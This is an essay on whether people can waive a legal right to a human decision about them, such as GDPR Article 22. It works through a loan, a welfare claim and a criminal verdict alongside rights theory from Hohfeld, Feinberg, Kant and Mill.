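# Whether individuals can waive a right to a human decision

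## The right to a human decision and reasons to give it up

A right to a human decision is an entitlement to have a human make, or at least review, a significant decision about oneself. Many lenders, employers, welfare offices and courts now use software to score people or to decide outright. The best-known version of the right is in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law, in force since 2018. Legislators designed it for people who do not want a machine to judge them, but some people would gladly accept an automated decision because it is faster or costs less, and the right then makes it harder for them to get one. Whether they can waive the right, meaning release the other side from its duty, depends a good deal on what the right is for.

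### Deciding first or reviewing afterwards

An automated decision is one that a computer system reaches with no meaningful human involvement. The word "meaningful" is needed because people are always involved at some stage, whether in choosing the data, writing the program or setting the cut-off score. Bygrave (2000) pointed out in *Minding the machine* that hardly any decision would qualify as "solely automated" if the phrase were read strictly. Huq (2020) compared how officials and machine-learning systems reach decisions in *A Right to a Human Decision*, and concluded that the right depends more on when a human takes part than on whether one does.

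In one form of the right, a human makes the original decision, as when a loan officer approves or rejects an application, perhaps with the help of a computer's score. In the other form, called human review, a machine decides and the person affected can then have a human reconsider the result. Laws differ over which form they protect. Shany, in *From digital rights to international human rights* (2023), found that some places frame the right as a ban on certain automated decisions, others as an opt-out and others as a right of appeal. Bans and opt-outs protect the human decision, while a right of appeal protects only human review. Kaminski and Urban, in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), defend an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, the American constitutional guarantee of fair procedure.

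Someone who gives up the right to a human decision but keeps the right to human review can still complain if the machine's decision is wrong. If they give up review as well, their only recourse is whatever the ordinary courts offer.

Either form can also offer little in practice. Guidance from Europe's data protection authorities, reprinted in *Should we ban automated decisions?* (Adams-Prassl 2025), treats a decision as fully automated if an employee routinely applies the machine's output without any real influence on the result. Under the guidance, the human must have the authority and competence to change the decision. A person who waives the involvement of an employee with neither gives up little.

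### From a French prohibition to a European right with exceptions

The right began in France, after a news report revealed SAFARI, a government project to link the records it held on every citizen through a single identifier. According to Djeffal (2020), in *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions*, French legislators had also noticed "crime coefficients" in the United States and feared that people would avoid responsibility by deferring to computers, though they granted that human judgement is fallible too. Article 2 of the law of January 1978, in the final text printed as the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), barred courts from basing any appraisal of human conduct on an automated profile. Public authorities and private bodies could use such a profile, but not as their only basis. Article 3 gave everyone a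 right, similar to human review, to know and contest the data and reasoning behind automated results used against them. Neither article had an exception for consent. The omission was probably deliberate, because Article 31 of the same law let people expressly agree to the storage of data about their race, politics or religion. When the European Commission took up the French rule in 1990, its draft had no exceptions either. The European Parliament proposed one in 1992 for people who had requested or consented to the assessment, but the Commission refused it. Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive therefore allowed automated decisions in connection with a contract or under a law with safeguards, but not on the basis of consent. That exception came only with the GDPR, whose Article 22 lifts the prohibition when a person explicitly consents but still guarantees them human intervention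 on request.

For almost forty years, on paper, European law mostly did not let people waive the right to a human decision, and then it came to allow waiver in part. Huq found that the French law and the directive had hardly any effect in practice, and Bygrave compared Article 15 to a house of cards because the right falls away if any one of its several conditions fails. Mendoza and Bygrave (2017), in *The Right Not to Be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling*, thought Article 22 stronger on its face but doubted that it would change much. According to Shany, the right has meanwhile spread to China, several American states and an African Union treaty. Adams-Prassl, by contrast, told the Oxford Faculty of Law in *The algorithmic boss* that Britain would have no general right to a human decision from January 2026.

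### A loan, a welfare claim and a verdict

Suppose a borrower wants 10,000 euros for a year and will repay it with interest at the end. The bank offers her an automated decision in one minute at 6.0% interest, or a loan officer's decision in ten working days at 6.5%. The higher rate covers the officer's time. With the human decision, she would pay 650 euros in interest instead of 600. She would like to take the automated offer.

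Credit is a natural test case because the GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of what the right covers. In a 1992 commentary that Bygrave quotes, the Commission accepted that a bank could approve loans on an automatic score alone. For a bad score, it suggested that the bank delay its final answer until someone had made a "flesh and blood" study of the case.

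This is sensible, but it assumes that an approved borrower has nothing to complain about. Bygrave doubted that. In his example, a fully automated assessment offers a customer a loan on terms she is happy with, but the program has ignored details of her life that would have earned her a larger loan on better terms. In the example here, the automated option is cheaper, but the borrower still cannot tell from the 6.0% alone whether a person who saw her whole file would have offered her 5%.

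The loan is also an easy case because she can wait. A welfare claimant who needs money this week may not be able to. If a machine can approve the benefit today and a caseworker cannot look at it until the rent is overdue, the claimant will agree to the machine, but that agreement may not count for much. Automation can save officials a lot of time. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) describes an AI tool that Nevada planned to use to cut the time for ruling on an unemployment-benefit claim from three hours to five minutes. The tool would read the hearing transcript and the documents and recommend an outcome, which a human referee would review and then sign or revise. The claimant would formally keep a human decision, but five minutes may be too little time for the referee to make a real one. Huq could imagine private companies routinely collecting consent to automated decisions,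 but thought it a different question whether a welfare agency could do so.

The hardest case is a criminal defendant who is offered an automated verdict, perhaps today, when a trial before a human judge would come only after months in custody. French law has treated courts as a special setting since 1978, and a later government reply published by the Assemblée nationale restates the ban on court decisions that rest on an automated assessment of someone's personality. American law leans the same way. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a sentencing judge to consult an algorithmic risk score as long as the score was not the determinative factor. Huq adds that if the constitutional right to a jury prevents a judge from replacing the jury, there is even more reason for it to prevent a machine from doing so.

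### Why have a human at all

Defenders of the right to a human decision usually appeal to accuracy, being heard, accountability or dignity. They seldom ask which of these a person could give up, though the answer differs from one to another.

The argument from accuracy is that machines make mistakes a person would catch. Huq describes how Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. A conscientious employee found the mistake. Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, explain why such cases will keep occurring. Developers train and test these systems for average performance, and a rule that works well on average can still fail an applicant whose relevant facts are missing from the data. If many lenders use the same system, it can fail the same applicant repeatedly,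 whereas human lenders would make different mistakes from one another.

If the reason for the right is accuracy, the borrower should be able to waive it, because it is then a kind of insurance and she can judge whether it is worth buying. Suppose a wrongful refusal would cost her 1,000 euros. The loan officer would have to reduce the chance of one by about five percentage points to justify the extra 50 euros, even leaving aside the ten days. The officer may instead increase that chance. Himmelreich (2026), in *Humans Out of the Loop*, argues that people who work with decision-support systems mistake difficult cases for easy ones, and so ignore the machine's advice when it would help them most. He recommends that decision makers who know this about themselves commit in advance to defer. Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, finds it puzzling that lawmakers insist on a human most firmly where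 the stakes are highest, given the evidence that automation works well in several high-stakes fields. Insisting on human judgement can make results worse, as it did in Flint, Michigan. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city dropped a machine-learning tool for locating defective water pipes and went back to human judgement, which, as Huq reports, found far fewer of them.

The Commission's leading reason in 1990 was that people should be heard. It wanted to protect their interest in taking part in decisions about them, and feared that institutions would otherwise judge a person by a "data shadow". A borrower can explain to a loan officer, for example, that she missed two payments because she was in hospital. Being heard also seems to be something a person can decline, since people invited to a hearing may stay at home and a borrower with a clean record may have nothing to explain.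 The defendant is in a worse position to decline, because he may not know which of his explanations would matter until somebody asks him questions.

It is less clear whether a person can waive the right when the reason for it is accountability. The Commission worried in 1992 that a computer's output looks so objective that officials would rely on it and abdicate their own responsibility. The borrower could presumably give up her own interest in having someone at the bank who must answer for her loan, but other customers share that interest. If loan officers no longer decide anything, the bank may soon employ nobody able to notice that the scoring has gone wrong, and she cannot accept that risk on behalf of the people who apply after her.

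Waiver is harder to justify when the right protects dignity. Bygrave regarded human dignity as the deepest concern behind the 1995 rule. He suggested that being judged by a machine can in itself be an insult, at least where the person had no reason to expect it or the organisation had no good reason to do it. He would give some weight to how the person perceives it, checked against what a considerable number of others would find reasonable. On that view, the borrower who doesn't mind being judged by a machine has probably not been insulted. The older view, which Cen and Raghavan trace to Kant, is that dignity is an inner worth that every human being has and that nobody can exchange or lose. Her dignity then cannot be weighed against fifty euros, whether or not she minds the machine's judgment.

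A right that exists to serve the borrower's interests therefore seems to be hers to waive, since she is usually the best judge of them, while a right that expresses her standing as a human being may not be. Shany thinks the right is becoming a human right and counts inalienability among the marks of one, but even if nobody can give up a right for good, its holder might still be able to set it aside for a single loan. The status argument also seems to matter more in some settings than in others. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, which those who would replace flawed humans with machines leave out. That argument is persuasive for decisions about guilt and punishment but harder to believe when the decision concerns half a percentage point of interest.

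### Whether there is much left to waive

All this assumes that the right achieves something. Adam-Prassl, in *The Right to a Human Decision* (2026; he usually spells the name Adams-Prassl), examines the motives behind Article 22, from accurate decisions to individual dignity, and concludes that it "has failed on all counts". His 2025 discussion note outlines his case. Regulators and courts across the EU disagree even about which decisions count as solely automated. He argues that the technical research does not support a general ban, and that adding a human to an automated process can sometimes worsen the results. He would replace the general right with rules for particular fields, including bans on automating a few decisions, such as dismissing an employee. Elsewhere he wants humans "before the loop", where the people affected help to shape a system, "after the loop", where they can challenge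 its decisions, and "above the loop", where someone regularly reviews its overall effects.

If he is right, the borrower who takes the machine's offer gives up very little, and the bank was asking 50 euros for a safeguard that mostly does not work. But some waivers would still matter. Challenging a decision after the loop is a form of human review, so a borrower who signs that right away loses something worth having by his own argument. The protections before and above the loop concern the system as a whole, so no single customer could waive them. The claim that human oversight fails is also more convincing on accuracy than on dignity. Evidence that human overseers miss errors weakens the case for wanting a human in order to avoid errors. A defendant who believes that human beings are owed a human judge can accept all of that evidence and ask for a better judge.

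Huq is as sceptical as Adams-Prassl about a general right to a human decision. He would replace it with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", one that meets standards of due process, privacy and equality. The borrower would then waive nothing by choosing the machine, and the dispute would be over whether she could accept a badly calibrated one for a still lower rate. But Huq also holds that nobody should use machines for ethical or otherwise morally charged judgements, and a criminal verdict is surely one. He objects because machines are unfit for such judgements, and the defendant's agreement would not change that.

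## What it means to waive, transfer, lose or not use a right

The borrower gives something up when she accepts the bank's one-minute decision. She might be releasing the bank from a duty on this one occasion, or giving up the right permanently. A law or a moral theory could forbid one of these and allow the other.

### Claims, duties and the power to release

Most writers on the subject use the vocabulary of the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918), who distinguished several things people call a right. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* defines the terms, one person has a claim that another do something if and only if the other has a duty to her to do it. So if the borrower has a claim to a loan officer's decision, the bank has a duty to provide one. A power is the ability to change someone's claims or duties, including one's own. A ship's captain uses a power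 when she orders a midshipman to scrub the deck, because her order gives him a new duty. Hohfeld's scheme also includes liberties, which are absences of duty, and immunities, which protect a person from other people's powers. The borrower has a liberty to try another bank, and she has an immunity if her own bank cannot cancel her claim without asking her.

A person waives a claim by using a power to release someone from the matching duty. A householder who invites a neighbour in waives her claim that he stay out, but she can still refuse him entry tomorrow. The encyclopedia distinguishes waiving a claim from annulling or transferring it. A computer's owner waives her claim that others leave it alone when she lets a friend use it, annuls the claim when she abandons the computer, and transfers the claim when she gives the computer away. A right to a human decision is hard to transfer. The borrower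 cannot give her brother the claim that a human assess her application, and a bank that charges her 50 euros less for waiving that claim is released from a duty but does not acquire a human decision for itself.

Agreeing to give up a right does not waive it unless the person has the power to waive it. If a tenant tells a neighbour to cut down the landlord's tree, the neighbour still has a duty to leave it standing, because the tenant has no power to release him from that duty. The French law of 1978 made no exception for consent, so consent would have had no effect there either.

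### Feinberg on the right to life

The standard account of how waiving a right differs from transferring, losing or not using it comes from an argument about euthanasia. The American Declaration of Independence lists life among the "unalienable" rights, so an opponent of euthanasia could argue that a patient who asks to die is trying to give up a right that nobody can give up. In *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life*, a lecture published as a journal article the next year, Feinberg (1977) tried to reconcile a right to die with an inalienable right to life.

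He first set aside two ways of losing a right without consenting to it. A person forfeits a right through fault or neglect, as a negligent motorist loses a driving licence. Locke and Blackstone thought that a murderer forfeits the right to life even though nobody can give that right away. The borrower might forfeit human review by missing the deadline for requesting it. The state can also annul a right. Feinberg pointed out that eighteenth-century writers used a separate word, "indefeasible", for rights that nobody could take from their holders. By "inalienable" they most likely meant rights that holders could not give away.

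That leaves waiving a right and alienating it, both of which a holder might do voluntarily. Waiving a right means giving up what it protects while keeping the right, and alienating it means giving up the right itself. Feinberg illustrated the difference with liberty. Suppose a man locks himself in a room and throws away the key, after arranging for someone to come by at nine each morning. If he changes his mind at ten, he has to wait twenty-three hours, but he keeps his right to liberty throughout and will get his liberty back. Another man contracts to become a slave for life in exchange for a million dollars, paid to a cause he favours. He has alienated the right, and afterwards he can go out only when his master lets him.

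Life is a harder case because nobody can give it up for a week and then resume it. Feinberg therefore imagined a community with an annual spring rite in which willing men hunt one another in a forest for an hour. Each releases the others from their duty not to kill him, and the survivors regain full protection when the hour ends. Feinberg contrasted this with a contract that permanently permits another person to kill the signer at any time. He admitted that the difference is one of degree, because a man in the rite cannot change his mind until the hour is up and so has in effect renounced his right for a short term. A living will, which its author can cancel at any time, is a waiver in the more familiar sense, and Feinberg classed voluntary euthanasia with it.

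Not using a right is different from waiving, transferring or losing it. A person who has a right to move to Chicago but stays at home has not waived anything, because nobody else's duties have changed. A borrower who has a right to human review but does not ask for it likewise leaves the bank's duty in place, at least until the deadline for asking.

Feinberg's argument also depends on a distinction between discretionary and mandatory rights. A discretionary right is one its holder may choose whether to exercise. A mandatory right can be exercised in only one way, so its holder also has a duty. The usual example, which Feinberg took from the philosopher Martin Golding, is a child's right to education, since the child must go to school. Feinberg thought mandatory rights reasonable for children but demeaning for competent adults. If the right to life is discretionary, a patient who asks a friend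 to end his life gives up his life but not the right, because he is using the discretion it gives him. An inalienable right to life would therefore rule out the contract to kill but not voluntary euthanasia.

The weak point is the assumption that the right to life is discretionary. Feinberg defended it as a reading of the American founders, arguing that most of the rights they wrote about were protected options. Wolfe (2018) disagrees and argues that the word "unalienable" is what makes the Declaration count against euthanasia. Someone who believes that people have a duty to stay alive will agree with Wolfe, and Feinberg's distinctions cannot show that no such duty exists.

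Feinberg thought waiver had limits even on his own view. He thought the state could ban the spring rite, partly because it would leave widows and orphans and partly because men who feared disgrace might not be taking part voluntarily. Neither reason depends on the right being inalienable. He also took seriously a more radical position, that a fully informed and uncoerced adult could relinquish any right. He noted that a state that accepted this in principle might still refuse to enforce such a bargain, because it could never be sure enough that the choice was voluntary. According to *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, the idea of personal sovereignty in his later book *Harm to Self* includes a power to waive or transfer almost all of one's autonomy rights.

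In Feinberg's terms, the borrower who chooses the machine for this loan waives her right. She would relinquish it, at least against this bank, if she signed a contract under which no human there would ever have to decide about her again.

### Two stricter uses of "inalienable"

Other writers use "inalienable" in a stronger sense. In *Inalienable Rights*, McConnell (2000) holds that such rights restrict the people who hold them, because even the holder's consent does not justify others in encroaching on them. This is close to saying that the rights are unwaivable, meaning that the matching duty still binds when the holder consents to its breach. McConnell counts the right to life as inalienable, but argues that this does not make voluntary euthanasia or assisted suicide wrong.

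Another right on his list, a competent person's right not to receive medical treatment without consent, may be a better model for the loan case. A patient who agrees to an operation has used that right, and the surgeon still has to ask before the next one. Similarly, if the borrower has a right to choose who decides, she could use it to choose the machine every time, even if she could not give the right up. But choosing the machine would not be a use of a right to have a human decide regardless of her preference.

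Pino (2024), in *The Puzzle of Inalienable Rights*, offers a way to sort out these uses, at least for legal rights. A right may be inalienable in possession, so that its holder cannot stop having it, or in exercise, so that she must exercise it. In one of his examples, maternity leave, an employee whose right is inalienable in possession always has a claim to the leave but may stay at work. If the right is inalienable in exercise, she has to take the leave, and perhaps has to take action against an employer who refuses it. Pino argues that a right of this second kind is really a set of duties, and he suspects that people call it a right because a duty is easier to accept under that name. He would keep the term "inalienable right" for possession only. The right to privacy is inalienable in that sense, and people who give interviews or write memoirs still have it.

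His criticism applies to a law that obliged the borrower to insist on a loan officer. A milder law could leave her free to ask for an automated decision but forbid the bank to give her one. She would do nothing wrong by asking, but she would lack the power to release the bank from its duty. Pino similarly says that an employee may be unable to cancel the employer's duty to pay the minimum wage. An unwaivable right of this kind may still be paternalistic, but it does not impose a duty on the borrower.

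### Whether a right must include control

Some philosophers would deny that even the milder version is a right. On the will theory, which H. L. A. Hart defended, the function of a right is to give its holder control over another person's duty. Hart called the holder "a small scale sovereign". Nieswandt, in *Authority and Interest*, defines having a right on this theory as being able to enforce or waive someone else's duty. A right that its holder could not waive would therefore be a contradiction. Will theorists respond to this differently. Pino reports that Hart conceded that inalienable rights are a problem for the theory, Nigel Simmonds tried to accommodate them, and Hillel Steiner denied that any right can be inalienable.

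The main objection to the will theory is that some of the most important rights seem to be unwaivable, such as Neil MacCormick's example of the right not to be enslaved. The theory also has trouble with infants and comatose adults, who cannot control anyone's duties but surely have a right not to be tortured. MacCormick and Joseph Raz preferred the interest theory, on which the function of a right is to make its holder better off. In Raz's version, someone has a right if, other things being equal, an aspect of her well-being is a sufficient reason to hold others to a duty. This theory allows for unwaivable rights because a person may be better off without the power to release others from their duties. However, it has trouble with strong interests that do not give rise to rights. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a person whose spouse holds a winning lottery ticket has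 a strong interest in the payout, but no right that the lottery pay her spouse.

If the law forbids the bank to accept the borrower's waiver, a will theorist would conclude that she has no right to a human decision. The bank has a duty, and if a regulator can lift it, the regulator has the control she lacks. She pays the higher rate and waits ten days whether or not she has a right, but the legislature could not defend the rule as giving her control over how the bank treats her.

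An interest theorist has to ask whether the power to waive is good for people in the borrower's position, which depends on the facts. On the earlier figures, borrowers who would choose the machine are better off without the power only if a loan officer would reduce the chance of a wrongful refusal by more than about five percentage points. So the interest theory permits an unwaivable right here but does not require one. Gopal Sreenivasan has proposed a hybrid theory on which the holder of a claim has as much control over the corresponding duty as advances her interests. This seems to fit the loan well, since it might give the borrower the power to waive this decision but not the power to waive all later ones.

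### Who can release the court

So far, the bank has owed its human decision only to the borrower. If it also owes that duty to someone else, her agreement cannot release it from all of the duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that some duties have a direction, meaning that one person owes them to a particular other person. Someone who breaks a promise wrongs the promisee, who may deserve an apology or compensation and could have released him beforehand. A rich person's duty to give to charity has no such direction, so no particular poor person can release him from it.

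Feinberg considered a version of the right to education that works this way. On this version, every citizen has a right to live in an educated society, so each child has a duty to the others to attend school, and only they could excuse the child. Feinberg thought this coherent, though not what people usually mean by a right to education. Similarly, he said that a person whose family depends on him may have a duty to them not to kill himself, and that he cannot release himself from it.

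A criminal court might owe human judgment both to the defendant and to the public in whose name it convicts. If so, a defendant who accepts an automated verdict releases the court only from what it owes him. The court must still provide a full human judgment because it owes one to the public. If it used the machine anyway, it would no longer wrong him but would still wrong the rest of the public, so only they could complain. A welfare agency may be in the same position, since it decides on the public's behalf and with public money. A private bank probably is not, unless the law gives it such a duty.

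A court's duty can benefit the public without being owed to the public. Raz held that a journalist has a right to protect sources because of the general public's interest in independent media. Frances Kamm objected that the journalist's own interest is then not sufficient for the duty, as Raz's definition of a right requires. Whoever is right about the definition, the people whose interests justify a duty may not be the people to whom it is owed. The public's interest in human judges might be a good reason for legislators to deny defendants the power to waive a human judge, but it does not by itself show that defendants lack that power.

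### Kinds of waiver

A person who can waive a right may be able to do so only for some purposes. The bank could ask the borrower for much more than permission to run this one loan application through its software.

| What varies | Narrower waiver | Broader waiver | What changes for the borrower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of decisions | This loan application | All the bank's future decisions about her | She cannot foresee what later decisions will concern |
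| Revocability | She can withdraw at any time | She cannot withdraw, either for a fixed period or ever | A change of mind may come too late |
| Timing | She agrees after she knows the outcome | She agrees before she knows the outcome | Beforehand, she has to guess whether she will want a human |
| Stage | She gives up the officer's first decision but keeps human review | She gives up human review as well | Without review, she may have to go to court over a mistake |

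Not every combination is possible. A waiver covering all future decisions has to come before anyone knows their outcomes. The borrower has to decide whether to let the machine go first before she sees its answer, but she can see the answer before deciding whether to give up review. Being able to revoke a waiver helps little when the decision takes one minute. Once the software has refused her, changing her mind is useful only if she still has the right to ask for review.

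The mildest waiver would come from a borrower who already has the loan at 6.0% and tells the bank that she doesn't need anyone to look at it again. At the other extreme, a new customer signs a form that gives up every human decision and review for as long as she banks there, with no way to withdraw. Both might be called waivers, but the new customer has nearly relinquished the right. On Feinberg's view, making the right inalienable would be an obstacle only to what the new customer did.

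### What follows if dignity is inalienable

A person could waive the right to a human decision even if the right were inalienable. A defender of human decisions may argue that nobody can waive it because it protects dignity, which is inalienable. But inalienable here means that a person cannot cease to have dignity. If the right is inalienable in the same way, a borrower who takes an automated offer still has the right and can insist on a loan officer next time, just as Pino's memoir writer still has a right to privacy.

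Someone who argues from dignity needs a further premise to show that a loan applicant cannot waive the right to a human decision even once. The premise might be that an automated decision degrades a person even when she freely chooses it, or that the bank owes human judgment to other people too. Such a premise could be true of a criminal verdict and false of a loan. Dignity is supposed to be equally inalienable in both cases, so its inalienability alone cannot establish the premise. Even if the argument from dignity fails, the applicant may still be unable to waive the right. She needs the power to release the bank from its duty, and a legislature may have withheld that power for reasons unrelated to dignity.

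## Arguments that dignity limits what a person can consent to

To show that the borrower cannot waive a human decision even once, defenders of dignity usually argue that a machine's judgment treats her as less than a person, and that she cannot make this acceptable by agreeing to it. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. Every person has a worth that is not hers to trade, and nobody may treat her in a way that denies it.
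2. Anyone who leaves the judgment of a person to a machine alone denies that worth.
3. The person's consent does not change what the treatment expresses about her.
4. So her consent does not make the treatment permissible.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and it applies whatever the stakes, because none of the premises depends on them. If the argument is sound, it rules out the one-minute loan as firmly as an automated murder verdict. Anyone who would ban the verdict but allow the loan has to reject one of the premises or restrict it to some kinds of decision.

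### A worth without a price

The belief that people have a worth they may not trade owes most to Immanuel Kant. In *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785), he wrote that a thing has a price if something equivalent could replace it, and dignity if nothing could. He thought that skill and hard work have a price, and that only morality, and humanity insofar as it is capable of morality, has dignity. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he concluded that a person can demand respect from everyone else but must not forfeit it himself.

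Kant applied this strictly. He counted selling a tooth to be implanted in someone else's jaw as "partial self-murder", though he allowed a patient to have a diseased organ removed. He thought even selling one's hair was not quite blameless. Few people would now go that far about hair, and Kant's own scheme still lets people sell many things. A labourer who sells forty hours of his week has sold something with a price, and he keeps his dignity. The borrower gives up less than the labourer does. She keeps her body intact, saves ten days, and agrees only to a different procedure for deciding on her application.

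A defender of the argument could answer that the borrower gave up her treatment as a person for fifty euros. In *The dignity of humanity*, Bader reads Kant as holding that dignity is a status, not a very large amount of value. To have it is, roughly, to belong to the group for whom any acceptable principle of action must be able to hold. The borrower could not exchange such a status for any sum. The discount therefore doesn't affect whether automated judgment conflicts with her status, and if there is no conflict, she may as well take the money. So she can agree that her worth is not hers to trade and still apply for the cheaper loan, unless someone shows that automated judgment denies that worth.

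It is also unclear who could hold the borrower to a duty to refuse. If she owes the duty to herself, she should be able to release herself from it, since people can usually release others from duties owed to them. Kant, discussing suicide, answered that nobody can have the authority to withdraw from all obligation, because that would be a contradiction. This may be a good answer about someone who means to end his life, and with it his existence as a moral agent, but it does not cover the borrower, who will have as many obligations after the machine's decision as before.

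### What a machine's judgment might deny

It is harder to show that judging someone by machine alone denies her worth. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (Orwat, Bareis and colleagues, 2022) starts from the "object formula", which forbids treating people as mere objects for achieving others' goals. Scoring systems learn patterns from data about large numbers of people and sort each new person into a ready-made group. In a fully automated decision, the system usually takes nothing else about her into account, and it cannot justify the result to her. The paper also cites a Finnish tribunal that objected to assessing one person's creditworthiness from statistics about others, in a discrimination case about automated credit.

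A loan officer who looks up the default rate for people with the borrower's income is also judging her by what other people did. Every lender has to do this to some extent, since nobody has yet seen whether she will repay this loan. Orwat and colleagues accept that human decision makers also treat people as numbers, but they reply that a human can go on to consider the rest of her situation and give reasons.

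Both differences depend on the officer and the software. A rushed officer may read only the score. Software built on a language model can now process a letter about the borrower's weeks in hospital and generate a reply with reasons, although it is doubtful that these are always the reasons that produced the decision. The same doubt applies to loan officers. A better system would resolve the complaint that relevant facts are ignored. A defender who thinks no machine could ever be good enough must hold that having a human judge matters in itself.

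The philosopher Arthur Kuflik wrote about giving up self-government in general in "The Inalienability of Autonomy" (1984), then turned to machines in *Computers in control* (1999). There he discussed the complaint that some tasks are unsuitable for anyone or anything but oneself, even if a computer would do them more reliably. His examples are choosing a gift for a friend and solving the daily crossword. He concluded that it can matter how an outcome comes about and who brings it about.

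However, the point of these activities lies partly in doing them oneself. A friend learns little about how well the giver knows him from a gift that a computer picked. Lending at 6.0% lacks this personal element, and hardly anyone feels slighted when a cash machine refuses a withdrawal because the account is empty. In a guilty verdict, a court blames the defendant on behalf of a community, and it is doubtful that software can blame anyone. A credit decision falls between the cash machine and the verdict, since it involves predicting whether the borrower will keep a promise. It is probably closer to the cash machine, as long as the bank treats a low score as a forecast and not as a finding about the borrower's character.

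### Whether consent changes what the treatment expresses

An automated decision that would insult a borrower if the bank imposed it on her might not insult her if she chose it, because consent often changes what an act expresses. Reading a man's diary is contemptuous if he has forbidden it but friendly if he has asked for an opinion. But if a man agrees, for pay, to stand in the street with a sign saying that people of his race are inferior, his agreement doesn't change what the sign means. The difference seems to be that reading the diary is offensive because it ignores the owner's wishes, while the sign is insulting whatever the man holding it wants.

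People would resent an automated loan decision in large part because the bank never asked them. But the bank asked this borrower and offered her a loan officer, so her case resembles the diary example. An automated verdict might resemble the sign example, if it conveys to the public that defendants are not worth a judge's time.

A defender can also argue that the borrower shows too little respect for herself by consenting. Kant called this fault servility. His examples include begging, flattery and letting others trample on one's rights with impunity. These don't fit the borrower well, since the bank has not trampled on a right that she waived. Kant also warned against debts for which one cannot provide full security, so he might have objected to the loan itself, even if a person had decided on it.

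Thomas Hill offered a more useful test in *Servility and self-respect* (1973). His examples include a wife who always defers to her husband and an "Uncle Tom", a Black man who accepts an inferior place among white people. Something seems wrong with how they live, yet nobody else seems entitled to complain if they sacrifice only their own interests. Hill's explanation, as he restated it in *Self-respect reconsidered* (1982), is that servile people fail to appreciate their equal basic rights, either because they don't know they have them or because they value them less than they should. He presented this as one way of lacking self-respect, not the only one.

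Whether the borrower's choice is servile, then, depends on whether she understands and values the right she is setting aside. If she knows that she could have a loan officer, would insist on one in a more complicated case, and takes the fifty euros because her record is clean, her choice is not servile. Another customer may accept the same offer because she thinks people like her should not take up an officer's time. Her choice would be servile, but neither the bank nor a court could tell from the applications which customer was which. A ban on automated loans would stop both of them, and it probably wouldn't improve the second customer's opinion of herself.

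Servile people may not be fully to blame for failing to respect themselves. In *The Rationality of Valuing Oneself*, Stark (1997) reconstructs Kant's case for a duty of self-respect. On this account, persons have absolute worth, so others must respect them and they must respect themselves, which means regarding and treating themselves as having the same moral status as everyone else. Stark argues that this commits Kant to the implausible view that nobody could sincerely and reflectively believe herself inferior, and that servile people either deliberately ignore their worth or deceive themselves about it.

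If Stark is right that this is implausible, some people who waive a human decision out of low self-regard are mistaken about their standing. A welfare claimant who has spent years in waiting rooms may believe that he ranks below the people behind the counter. Telling him that he is entitled to a caseworker, and that other claimants insist on one, seems likely to help him more than removing the automated option.

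Even if the borrower did fail to respect herself, it would not follow that the bank has wronged her or that a legislature may stop her. Kant placed duties to oneself in his doctrine of virtue, which covers duties that nobody else may enforce. *Do not become the servants of men*, an article in the *Revista de Filosofía*, uses Kant's lectures of 1784–85 to defend a duty not to let other people use us, which comes closer to involving the bank. But the bank and the borrower use each other whenever it lends to her at interest, whether an officer or a program approves the loan.

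### Slavery and the one-minute loan

A contract to sell oneself into slavery is the standard example of an agreement that consent cannot make acceptable. John Stuart Mill, who opposed most interference with people's choices about their own lives, accepted in *On Liberty* (1859) that such a contract should be void. He argued from liberty rather than dignity. In his view, others should normally leave a person's voluntary choices alone out of regard for his liberty, and his choice is evidence that he finds the thing desirable or at least endurable. A man who sells himself uses his liberty to give up all later use of it. "It is not freedom", Mill wrote, "to be allowed to alienate his freedom." After the sale the man stays because he has to, so his staying is no longer evidence that slavery suits him.

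Mill added that ordinary life continually requires people to accept smaller limits on their freedom, and the one-minute loan looks like one of these. Slavery is permanent, covers a person's whole life and takes away the power to choose again, whereas the machine decides only one application. A borrower who dislikes the answer can try another bank that afternoon, and next year she can pay for the loan officer. The machine's refusal might stay on her record for longer than that, but so might an officer's.

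Mill's reason may leave out part of what is wrong with slavery. Suppose a man leased himself to a master for one weekend. He would keep nearly all his later choices, but many people would still find the arrangement degrading. They have a point, so a short duration does not settle whether the arrangement is acceptable. But the comparison counts against scoring a loan applicant with software only if scoring degrades her in something like the way that owning her does, and a bank that scores her application does not own her or give her orders.

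A standing waiver is closer to slavery in the respects that concerned Mill, especially if the person who gave it cannot cancel it. If lenders, landlords and employers all relied on one shared waiver, she might have no alternative, and she would nearly have alienated the right in Feinberg's sense.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a borrower takes out a loan every year for ten years, and that having a machine decide instead of a loan officer saves her 50 euros each time. In nine of those years she has nothing to explain. In the other, which she cannot predict, she has missed payments because of an illness, and a hearing with the officer would be worth 300 euros to her. If she chooses each year, she uses the machine nine times, saves 450 euros and gets her hearing when she needs it. If she signs a ten-year waiver at the start, she saves 500 euros but loses the hearing, so she is only 200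 euros better off than if she had used the officer every time. Being able to choose each year is therefore worth 250 euros to her.

The bank could offer her an extra 30 euros a year for that freedom, which would more than cover the loss on these figures. But 300 euros is only her estimate of what a hearing is worth, and an irrevocable waiver would prevent her from acting on a better estimate later. Mill thought that the law should perhaps allow some liberty to back out of every contract except those about money or money's worth. He also reported Wilhelm von Humboldt's stricter view that agreements involving personal relations or services should never legally bind anyone beyond a limited time.

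Mill's exception for money seems to cover the discount but not a promise never to ask for a human. He also held that a person who has encouraged others to rely on her is morally obliged to take that into account. A reasonable rule might let the borrower cancel a standing waiver at any time but require her to return any payment for the remaining years.

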